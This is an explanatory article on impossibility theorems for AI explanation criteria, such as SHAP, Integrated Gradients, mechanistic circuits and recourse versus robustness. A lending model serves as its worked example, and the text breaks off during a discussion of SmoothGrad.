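# Impossibility results for explanation criteria and what they imply for interpretability standards

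## What explanation criteria are and what an impossibility theorem about them says

An explanation of an AI model is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why the model gives the outputs it gives. Researchers have proposed many criteria, or conditions that a good explanation should meet. Some concern the explanation's form, such as whether its numbers add up to the required total. Others concern how well it matches the model, or whether a second analyst would arrive at the same explanation. Researchers usually call a criterion an axiom once it is precise enough to use in a proof. An impossibility theorem about explanations proves that no method can meet a certain combination of criteria, or that a method which meets them still cannot do a certain job. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected dozens of impossibility theorems that bear on AI and found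 that some did not apply widely because they were too specific or relied on unstated assumptions.

The running example is a lender's credit model, which takes an applicant's income, debts, collateral and other details and returns the largest loan the lender will grant. An applicant who asks for more is refused and may want to know why. They may also want recourse, meaning a change they could make to their own features to get a different decision.

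### Scores for the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score intended to measure how much it mattered to the model's output. The score is always relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs that the method compares with the input being explained.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method, which builds on an idea from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output over a reference population. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages each feature's change over all orders. These averages are called Shapley values.

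Suppose a lender sets the loan limit at half the applicant's income, minus all of their debts, in thousands of euros. The average applicant earns 40 and owes 8, so the average limit is 12. Our applicant earns 30 and owes 12, so their limit is 3. If the features are independent, each SHAP score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average: 0.5 × (30 − 40) = −5 for income, and −1 × (12 − 8) = −4 for debts. The scores sum to −9, the difference between the applicant's limit and the average. This property, that the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline, is called completeness. SHAP also has linearity. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, as this one is, each feature's score depends only on its own function, so changing how the lender counts debts does not change the income score.

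Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, takes another route. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. At each point on the way it measures how fast the output F responds to a small change in feature i, and it accumulates the responses:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

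With the average applicant as baseline, this gives −5 and −4 again. The two methods disagree when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂). In a lending version, the limit is the smaller of what the applicant's income supports (10,000 euros) and what the collateral supports (30,000 euros), and the baseline is an applicant with neither. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Whichever feature is added second raises the limit from zero to 10,000, so each gets 5,000 on average. Integrated Gradients raises both features together, and the amount supported by income stays smaller throughout, so income gets the full 10,000 and collateral gets zero. Sundararajan and colleagues write of this disagreement that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

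The baseline matters just as much. For the same model and applicant, but with a baseline borrower whose income supports 20,000 and whose collateral supports 5,000, Integrated Gradients attributes about +10,700 to collateral and about −5,700 to income. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods, conclude that none is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report choices such as the baseline along with the scores.

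### Accounts of what happens inside

Attribution relates a network's inputs to its outputs. A mechanistic interpretation is a human-readable description of the steps by which the network computes its output, tied to the network's internal parts. Those parts are layers of simple units that pass along numbers called activations.

One form of explanation is a circuit, a part of the network's computational graph that an analyst thinks produces a behaviour. To find one, analysts typically replace a component's activations with those from a different run and measure how much the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the two usual checks. A circuit is necessary if disabling it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit is set to values from a corrupted input. Few circuits pass both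 checks and are also small. They report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

The other form matches the whole computation to a simple algorithm. Suppose an analyst believes that the lender's network first works out an applicant's ratio of debts to income and then refuses anyone whose ratio is above a threshold. The analyst needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, such as the ratio. To test the hypothesis, the analyst runs the network on one applicant with a ratio below the threshold and one with a ratio above it, then copies the activations that supposedly hold the ratio from the second run into the first. The algorithm predicts a refusal after this swap. If the network also refuses, the hypothesis has passed one test. The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is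 called the interchange intervention accuracy.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory, in which an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on matching parts have matching effects. In practice, researchers settle for approximate agreement, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats any accuracy below 100% as a measure of how approximate the abstraction is. The theory does not specify which interventions to test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so two analysts could honestly report different accuracies for the same algorithm.

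### Why the field turned to axioms

We usually can't judge an explanation by comparing it with the correct one, because nobody knows what the correct one is. In *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, Afchar, Guigue and Hennequin (2021) attribute the field's inconsistent definitions of "relevance" partly to this problem.

Indirect tests have problems too. A popular one alters the features with the highest scores and checks whether the model's output falls. In the loan case, that might mean giving a wealthy applicant a tiny income and leaving the rest of the file unchanged. The training data may contain no such applicant, so the output could be strange for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms because no test they could think of separated the effects of unnatural data from those of a misbehaving model or a bad attribution method. Many more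 tests have been developed since. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, and several studies that found many of the common ones unreliable.

The exceptions are all artificial. *Pando* (2026) uses test models built around a known decision tree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend a method that draws synthetic birds, removes a part such as the wings, and takes the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. But measuring importance by removal is itself a choice. In the example of the loan with two limits, removing either income or collateral reduces the loan from 10,000 to zero, so each feature has an importance of 10,000 and the scores sum to twice the loan. This third answer is correct if the question is how much the applicant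 would lose by losing either feature alone, but it violates completeness, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy.

Axioms are meant to settle such disputes by proof. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three axioms at once: local accuracy, missingness, and consistency. Local accuracy is their version of completeness. Missingness gives any absent feature a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination with the other features, its score does not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves the result again for a fixed meaning of "absent". This condition matters because an absent income could mean the income of a random applicant or that of applicants who resemble this one in other respects. Sarpong and Commey note that these two readings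 generally give different Shapley values when features depend on one another.

Integrated Gradients has uniqueness theorems too. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original 2017 claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four lists of axioms that do single out the method within stated classes of methods. Each method is therefore the only one that satisfies its own list, yet the methods still divide the same 10,000 euros differently, so a uniqueness theorem helps only someone who already accepts its axioms.

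A list of criteria made for one kind of explanation also does not carry over to the other. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same outputs on all inputs receive the same attributions. This requirement would be a mistake for mechanistic interpretations, which are meant to show how a network computes its outputs, because two such networks may compute them in quite different ways. Researchers have therefore proposed separate axioms for mechanistic interpretation.

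Axioms also appeal outside research, to auditors and standards bodies. An auditor is a person or organisation, independent of the developer, that checks a system against stated requirements and reports the result. A technical standard is a standards body's document setting out such requirements or ways to test for them. Both need criteria that give the same result whoever applies them. Otherwise, whether the lender got its certificate would depend on which auditor it hired.

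Mechanistic work is some way from that. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Barez and colleagues propose scoring every method on five dimensions, including stability, but concede that the pass marks may lack theoretical grounding.

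### How to read an impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) state in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an impossibility result cannot hold for all model classes, because most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly. Their main theorem applies to classes rich enough to contain certain functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. It therefore applies to a lender that uses a neural network, but not to one whose model class contains only weighted sums, like the first formula above.

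The same word can stand for different criteria in different papers, so readers need to check how each paper defines its terms. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method "complete" if its scores sum correctly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) calls a ranking "complete" if it has no ties, and Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of a behaviour that an interpretation accounts for. Here, completeness always has the first meaning, and a ranking without ties is called a full ranking.

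The order of "every" and "some" is easy to overlook and changes everything. Compare two claims:

- For every method with these properties, there is some credit model on which it misleads.
- Every method with these properties misleads on every credit model.

Most impossibility theorems about explanations make the weaker claim that an explanation fails for some model, rather than for every model. Such a theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't establish whether the particular model an auditor is examining is one of the bad cases. Bilodeau and colleagues grade a way of drawing conclusions from attributions by its worst performance over all the models in question. They do this because any rule, even one that ignores the evidence, is right about some model, and classical statistics also judges its tests by the worst case. Finding out how common the bad cases are takes a theorem about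 averages or an experiment, and they provide both. An auditor probably has more reason than an applicant to care about the worst case, since a lender with something to hide gets to choose the model.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines in unusual detail what happens when one criterion is dropped. It covers counterfactual explanations, which state what changes to the input would have changed the decision. The paper lists seven sets of axioms that no explainer can satisfy together. It also proves that, for every combination not ruled out by that list or by one earlier proposition, there is an explainer that satisfies it. One of the axioms, Success, requires the explainer to return an explanation for every query. Dropping Success removes the conflicts, but only because an explainer that never answers trivially satisfies all the other axioms, and such an explainer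 would not help a refused loan applicant.

### Four kinds of negative result

Some criteria contradict each other. Suppose the lender retrains its model and gets two versions that predict equally well, one relying mainly on income and the other on savings, which tend to rise and fall together. The existence of equally good models that rank the same features in opposite orders is called the Rashomon property. A faithful ranking, one that agrees with what each model does, must put income first for one version and savings first for the other. A stable ranking must stay the same after retraining, and a full ranking must have no ties. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves in four lines that no ranking can meet all three criteria when the Rashomon property holds, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified the proof. In this case, the contradiction is easy to avoid by allowing ties and reporting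 income and savings as joint first. The better-known theorems on fairness also prove a contradiction, between calibration and equal error rates.

Other criteria can be satisfied together but still do not answer the user's question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for rich model classes, scores with these two properties can leave the user no better off than guessing about what would happen if a feature changed. In the example of the loan with two limits, SHAP attributes 5,000 euros to collateral, even though more collateral would not raise the limit. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once. The error matters in practice because a standards body faced with a contradiction has to drop or weaken a criterion, whereas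 here it would need to add one tied to the applicant's question.

More than one explanation can also meet a list of criteria. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that does, and mechanistic interpretations often are not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that circuits, as it defines them, are not unique. One auditor might find a circuit in the lender's network that compares debts with income, and another might find one that compares debts with collateral. Both circuits could meet the criteria and reproduce the network's decisions on every test applicant. In Brcic and Yampolskiy's classification, this would be indistinguishability, where different underlying structures produce the same evidence, whereas contradictions between criteria would be trade-offs.

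Finally, a criterion may be trivial without some further restriction. A lender that sends every refused applicant the same letter has a perfectly stable explanation. Similarly, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that random scores can pass some stability axioms while carrying no information about the model. The more serious example is matching algorithms to activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) explains that one standard definition of causal abstraction requires only that some suitable map from network to algorithm exists, however complicated. If the applicant's income and debts are still recoverable from the activations, a complicated enough map can compute their ratio itself, and the analyst will then credit the network with a calculation that the map performed. Requiring a simple map, such as a linear one, makes the test nontrivial again, but it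 relies on an assumption about how networks store information that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't support.

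## Attributions that add up cannot be relied on for what-if questions

A refused applicant whose income has a SHAP score of −5 will probably want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their limit. The negative score does not guarantee that it would, although many people would conclude that income is holding the applicant back and that more should help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *PNAS* in January 2024 that this inference can fail and that no other way of reading the scores fixes it in general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has both completeness and linearity.

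### The applicant's question as a statistical test

Write f for the model, x for the applicant's features, X for a random input from the baseline distribution, E for the average over such inputs, and Φⱼ(f) for the score of feature j. The two properties are then:

- Completeness: Φ₁(f) + Φ₂(f) + … = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- Linearity: if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then Φⱼ(f) = Φ(fⱼ), the score that feature j would get if fⱼ were the whole model.

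A model with a single feature has a single score, so completeness determines it. Linearity carries this over to every model that is a sum of one-feature functions:

Φⱼ(f) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

On such models, all complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, therefore give the same scores. A feature's score is what it contributes at the applicant's value minus what it contributes on average over the baseline. But the applicant asked about a slope, which this formula does not include.

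Bilodeau and colleagues turn the applicant's question into a hypothesis test. They pick a distance δ and ask how the model behaves as feature j varies between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. For recourse, one hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature over this interval, and the other is that it falls. They also study spurious features, which a model should not rely on, such as a watermark in a photograph. For these, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as the feature varies, and the alternative is that it changes by a material amount.

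A test, in this setting, is any rule that takes the attribution scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that is false. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability q, by tossing a biased coin, has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any test that uses only its scores,

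specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such test can guarantee more than the coin does.

### Three loan models with one score

The proof works because the score depends on the model's behaviour both near the applicant and far away, so changes in one can offset changes in the other. The income part of the lender's model illustrates this. The applicant earns 30 (in thousands of euros, as before), and the baseline consists of equal numbers of borrowers who earn 20 and borrowers who earn 60. The lender might turn income into part of the loan limit in any of the three ways below, with straight lines between the listed points.

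| Income | Rising model | Flat model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 30 (the applicant) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 35 | 17.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In all three models the applicant's income contributes 15 and the baseline average is 20, so the score is −5. But an extra 1,000 euros of income raises the limit by 500 euros in the rising model, leaves it unchanged in the flat model, and lowers it by 1,000 euros in the falling model. The applicant's current limit is also the same in all three, so neither the score nor the limit distinguishes the models.

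Any test for whether income matters near 30 receives the same scores for the flat and rising models, so it must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, r, for both. The null hypothesis is true for the flat model, so specificity is at most 1 − r. It is false for the rising model, so sensitivity is at most r. Their sum is therefore at most 1, as the theorem states. Comparing the rising and falling models gives the same bound for recourse.

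The score can also change while the applicant's prospects stay the same. If the rising model is unchanged for incomes from 20 to 35 but contributes 50 instead of 30 at an income of 60, the baseline average goes up to 30 and the applicant's score drops to −15. If it contributes only 10 at 60, the average is 10 and the score is +5. So the rule "a negative score means that more income helps" can fail on rising models as well as on falling ones. In the worst case, its specificity and sensitivity are both zero, which is much worse than random guessing.

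Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any complete and linear method. They fix whatever local behaviour they like, then adjust the model elsewhere until the method gives the required score. The construction needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the interval the user asks about, so that there is somewhere to make the adjustment. The model class must also contain functions made of a few straight pieces, like those in the table. ReLU networks, a common type whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, can represent such functions exactly.

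The assumption about the baseline also shows which what-if question an attribution can answer. If the baseline is a single borrower who earns 34 and is otherwise identical to the applicant, completeness makes the scores sum to the difference between the applicant's limit and that borrower's. That difference is how much the applicant's limit would change with an income of 34, but we can get the same number without attribution by running the model on both borrowers and subtracting.

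### How often the sign misleads

Even for a smooth curve that gives no one special treatment, the sign of an attribution can mislead as badly as it does for the falling model. Take f(x) = 2x² − x, explained at x = 1, with a baseline that is equally likely to be +√0.75 or −√0.75. The model's output at 1 is 2 − 1 = 1. On the baseline, x² is always 0.75 and x averages zero, so the average output is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The attribution is therefore 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but the slope of f is 4x − 1, which is +3 at x = 1, so increasing the feature a little raises the output steeply.

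With a general multiplier a in place of 2, the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope at 1 is 2a − 1. The attribution is negative when a is below 4 and the slope is positive when a is above 0.5, so their signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, that happens about 31% of the time.

In this family, a user who goes by the sign of the attribution is right 69% of the time, which is no better than always answering "falling" without seeing an attribution. The slope is negative in 69% of cases, but the attribution is negative in all but about 3 cases in 100,000, so the user will almost always answer "falling". Among the models with a positive slope, the attribution is positive too in roughly one case in 10,000.

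However, a user who knows the baseline and knows that the model has the form ax² − x can work out a from the attribution, and then the slope, which equals 8 times the attribution plus 7. An attribution of −0.5 gives the correct slope of +3, whereas its sign alone would suggest a negative slope. The user can make this inference only by knowing things about the model that the explanation does not provide.

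### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on real data, because results for hand-made curves and polynomials don't establish what happens with networks that people actually train. For each network, they computed SHAP, Integrated Gradients and simpler scores for various features, and compared these with the network's actual behaviour. They checked whether the output rose or fell as the feature increased for recourse, and whether it stayed flat or varied for spurious features.

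An ROC curve shows how much specificity a test gives up for each gain in sensitivity as its threshold moves, and guessing produces the diagonal. The results for SHAP and Integrated Gradients lay near the diagonal, both for recourse on a dataset of wine quality ratings and for spurious features on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Some tests had an accuracy above 50% because one answer was more common in the data, but guessing with the same bias did as well.

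In some comparisons, the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input, did better than the more elaborate methods. The gradient does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In other comparisons, every method, including the gradient, was near chance.

Unlike the theorem, these experiments are strong evidence that the bad cases aren't confined to contrived functions, because nobody designed the networks to fool anyone. However, wine ratings and CIFAR-10 are small problems by current standards, and the experiments don't provide a failure rate that an auditor could apply to a particular lender's model.

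### Gradients cannot add up as well

Gradients sometimes did better, but Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) had already shown in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no method can follow the local slope and still produce scores that add up. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region it is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret ask that the scores depend only on the weights and constant of the region that contains the input, not on where in the region the input lies. They call this property weak dependence, and plain gradients have it.

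Completeness conflicts with weak dependence. As the input moves within a region, the output changes, so under completeness the sum of the scores must change too, but weak dependence keeps every score fixed.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a broader result, because they use "completeness" in a wider sense. They require only that some function can recover the output from the scores and the input together. With D features, a region has D weights and one constant, and D scores are too few to hold these D + 1 numbers. For instance, if income is the only feature, "half the income" and "half the income minus 5" have the same slope but different outputs, so a single score would have to record both the slope and the constant. This argument assumes that scores vary continuously with the weights, which their definitions don't require. Without such a condition, one could pack two numbers into one by alternating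 their digits. The gap is technical, since no practical method does this.

They also show how the conflict affects Integrated Gradients. Let f be x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and zero otherwise, with a baseline of zero for both. The inputs (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4) all lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Integrated Gradients assigns them the scores (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6). So x₂ ranks higher at the first input, the features tie at the second, and x₁ ranks higher at the third, although the model's local behaviour is the same at all three. The ranking depends on how much of the straight path from the baseline lies in the other region, where x₂ has the larger effect.

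Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this is a contradiction between criteria, and the way out is to give up the idea of one score per feature. Srinivas and Fleuret add a score for each bias, the constant built into each of the network's units. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

holds exactly, where the bₖ are the biases. The gradients and the bias terms together satisfy weak dependence and also recover the output. The price is an explanation with as many extra entries as the network has biases. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret merge everything back into a single picture called FullGrad, which did better than existing methods in their tests of removing pixels. But they take absolute values and rescale before merging, so the picture no longer adds up to the output.

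### High scores for features that don't matter

Some users don't need a slope and only want to know which features the decision depended on. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that SHAP can get even this wrong. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. By a duality result, an irrelevant feature is also never needed to change the decision.

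One of their examples has four yes-or-no features and can be read as a lending decision. Suppose a lender sends a file to manual review if exactly one of three required documents is missing and the loan is large. An applicant has supplied all three documents and wants a large loan, so there is no review. The three documents together guarantee that outcome, and no smaller set of them does, even with the loan size added. The loan size is therefore irrelevant. With all 16 combinations of features equally likely as the baseline, the exact Shapley values are about −0.12 for each document and +0.17 for the loan size, so the irrelevant feature has the highest score.

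The value of 0.17 arises because, until all three documents are known to be in the file, knowing that the loan is large doubles the average chance of a review. SHAP averages over all these states of partial knowledge, including many that do not describe this applicant. Whether the result is misleading depends on whether the user wants to know about the applicant's own file or about the population. Huang and Marques-Silva hold that users of explanations want to know about the individual case, which is plausible for a refused applicant. Their claim has met resistance. They disclose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did not accept the paper, and they recommend reading the public reviews.

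They prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards. In a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang report how common the problems are among all Boolean functions of four variables:

- In more than 99% of the functions, an irrelevant feature can receive a nonzero score.
- In more than 55%, an irrelevant feature can score higher than a relevant one.
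- In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature can have the highest score of all.

Most of these functions are very different from any model that people would train, so the percentages don't measure how often attributions fail in practice. However, the article cites later work that found some of the same problems in practical decision trees and decision graphs.

It also has an example that connects this line of work to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Two decision trees both predict one activity for every honours student. They differ only in their predictions for arts students who are not on the honours list. The first tree predicts 4 or 7 activities for these students, depending on their background, and the second predicts 2 or 3. For an honours student in the sciences, honours status ranks first in the second tree,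 as one would expect. In the first tree its score is exactly zero, while field of study and background both have nonzero scores. As with the borrowers who earn 60, changing how the model treats other people changes this student's explanation.

Marques-Silva and Huang name two causes, which are that SHAP considers every subset of fixed features and that it does arithmetic on the class values. Researchers who propose repairs disagree about how much of SHAP to keep. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) locates the fault in the definition of the scores rather than in the software that estimates them. It keeps Shapley's way of dividing a payoff but changes the payoff. One natural choice is a payoff of 1 when the fixed features are sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. In the loan example, each document then scores 1/3 and the loan size scores 0. But the scores now sum to 1 instead of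 to the model's output minus its average on the baseline, so they no longer satisfy completeness.

Others replace the Shapley formula itself. The conference version of *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) mentions several such proposals, including power indices, which political scientists developed to measure each member's influence in a voting body. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) objects that measures not based on Shapley values can also produce unsatisfactory rankings. None of these repairs is designed to show whether a slightly higher income would raise the limit. An applicant can learn that a feature is relevant without learning in which direction, or how far, it would have to change.

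### Which models escape

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to simple model classes. The most thorough account of how simple they have to be is a follow-up by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, whose latest version dates from 30 November 2026. The paper represents what the recipient already knows as a class of possible models. The applicant sees their limit and rules out every model that would have set a different one. Then they see the explanation and rule out every model that would have received a different explanation. The paper counts the explanation as informative if this last step narrows down how the model might treat a random sample of other applicants. More precisely, there must be a positive probability of drawing a sample on which the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of outputs than before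 the explanation.

By this standard, SHAP is completely uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each person in a sample in their own tiny region and give them any output without changing the applicant's scores.

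The same holds for sums of one-feature functions if each function is a tree of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such sums exactly. The three income curves above were also one-feature functions. An additive model avoids this problem only if its parts are simple too, as they are in a weighted sum.

If the recipient knows that the tree has at most K levels of questions, SHAP becomes informative. A tree of that depth has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so a large enough sample leaves none of them free to vary. But a tree with 20 levels can have more than a million outputs, and the argument then requires a sample of about that size to show that the explanation excludes anything. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

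Their results on gradients show that dropping completeness is not enough to solve the problem. Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the recipient knows a limit on how steep the function can be, because the slope can still change completely very close to the applicant. They become informative once the recipient also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. This may partly explain why gradients did well in some of the experiments and not in others, if some of the trained networks were smoother than others, though nobody seems to have tested this.

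Günther and colleagues also prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explained cases, so an auditor who collects a thousand SHAP explanations of an unrestricted model still cannot exclude with certainty any pattern of decisions on other applicants. An auditor with good reason to think that most trained models are well behaved could still learn a lot from those explanations about which patterns are probable, a case the paper leaves to future research. Günther and colleagues consider only tabular data, and they accept that explanations from complex models can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

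"Uninformative" can also understate how useful an explanation is. Günther and colleagues apply the term to counterfactual explanations that name an approved version of the applicant's file without guaranteeing that it is the nearest one. Such an explanation fails their test because it settles the outcome only for a single point, which a random sample will almost surely miss. But if the explanation is "with an income of 34 and everything else unchanged, you would have been approved", that point may be all the applicant needs. A guarantee that no approved file is closer would make the explanation informative for every class they consider, since all nearer files must then be refusals. Practical search methods do not provide this guarantee.

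### Asking the model directly

A person who can run the model has a much plainer option, which is to change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works where attributions fail. To test whether a feature is spurious, evaluate the model at n values within δ of the applicant's value, and reject the null hypothesis if any output differs from the original. If the feature really has no effect, the outputs never differ, so the specificity is exactly 1. If the output does vary, and cannot change faster than a rate L, it must depart from the original value over a whole stretch of the interval and not just at one point. Each evaluation then has some minimum chance of landing there. The resulting sensitivity is

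1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε sets how much variation counts as material. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.2, ten evaluations give a sensitivity of about 89% and twenty give about 99%.

The guarantee for direct querying depends on the rate L, which few people know for a neural network. But it only requires a limit on the model's steepness, whereas Günther and colleagues showed that gradient explanations also need a limit on how fast the slope changes. Even without a value for L, each query gives the model's actual output at that point. Exact Shapley values take at least as much computation as direct querying, because they require the model's average output for every subset of features, and 20 features have over a million subsets.

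The method takes much more computation when people want to change several features together, because the number of combinations grows very quickly. It also requires a specific question like "Would 2,000 euros more income raise the limit?", which translates directly into a query, unlike "why was I refused?" Finally, it requires access to the model. Lenders have access and auditors may be able to demand it, but applicants normally have to rely on someone else to run the query. The answer holds only as long as the lender keeps using the same model.

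## Stability conflicts with advice on what to change and with full rankings

A lender that queries its own model can find out which changes would get a refused applicant approved, but it may be unable to report them as one score per feature without giving near-identical applicants very different scores. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no attribution method can both point every applicant towards a change that works and be robust, meaning that its scores vary smoothly from one applicant to the next. Stability under retraining conflicts instead with the demand for a full ranking.

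### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema and colleagues treat an attribution as a direction to move in. Scores of +2 for income and −1 for debts tell the applicant to earn 2 more for every 1 of debt they pay off. Let x be the applicant's features and δ the greatest distance they can move, since few people can double their income in a reasonable time. T(x) is the set of files y that the applicant could reach and would be satisfied with, for example because the lender would approve them. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, for every applicant whose T(x) is not empty,

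φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x).

This definition is permissive because it accepts any direction that leads to a satisfactory file, ignores the size of the scores, and allows any scores for applicants who have no options. A method is robust here if φ is continuous, so that the scores of two applicants become arbitrarily close as their files do. This is also a weak requirement, because continuous scores can still change very quickly. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Using the difference between the nearest approved file and the applicant's own as the scores is recourse sensitive, and giving everyone the same scores is robust.

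The paper's main example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out enough from the background. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's, scaled so that the website accepts any picture with |x| ≥ 1, and suppose a user can change x by at most 1. A user at −0.3 can get accepted by lowering x by 0.7, but raising it would take 1.3, which is too far. Recourse sensitivity therefore requires a negative score there and at every other x between −1 and 0. By the same reasoning, the score must be positive between 0 and 1. A continuous score would then have to be zero at 0, but recourse sensitivity requires a nonzero score there because a user at 0 can get accepted by moving 1 in either direction.

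If users can change x by up to 1.2, both directions work for everyone whose x is between −0.2 and 0.2. The score can then switch from negative to positive anywhere in that interval, but it still has to pass through zero there, and zero is wrong throughout the interval.

Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for when a method can have both properties if people can change only one feature. Roughly, the people who have an option must divide into a group that should move up and a group that should move down, and the two groups must not touch. For the picture check, the condition fails exactly when δ is at least 1 and less than 2. If δ is smaller, users near 0 have no options, so the score can cross zero there without violating either property. If δ is 2 or more, every rejected user can raise x far enough, so the method can give them all a positive score.

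The general theorem holds for any δ above zero and any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, provided that the goal is neither out of reach for everyone nor already met. For each such δ and goal, there is a continuous model on which all attribution methods fail. This is stronger than most theorems of its kind because every method fails on the same model, even one designed with full knowledge of that model. The theorem also covers more methods than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, since it does not assume completeness or linearity. Neither theorem measures how often such models occur, but Fokkema and colleagues expect them in most non-trivial model types, since adding one squared feature to a linear model is enough to produce one.

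In lending, the conflict can appear wherever there are two routes to approval. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income or collateral of at least 40, in thousands of euros, and applicants can change their figures by at most 5. An applicant with an income of 35.1 and collateral of 34.9 can get approved only by earning more, while one with an income of 34.9 and collateral of 35.1 can get approved only by adding collateral. Although these applicants are almost identical, a recourse-sensitive method must put nearly all the weight on income for the first and on collateral for the second. A continuous method would have to give both features zero weight for an applicant with exactly 35 of each, even though that applicant could get approved by raising either one.

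### How particular methods fail

SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input. Its scores always vary continuously with the input, so it must sometimes fail on recourse. For f(x) = x² and a user who wants a higher output, it gives the score 2x. At x = 0 the score is zero, although a large enough move in either direction would help.

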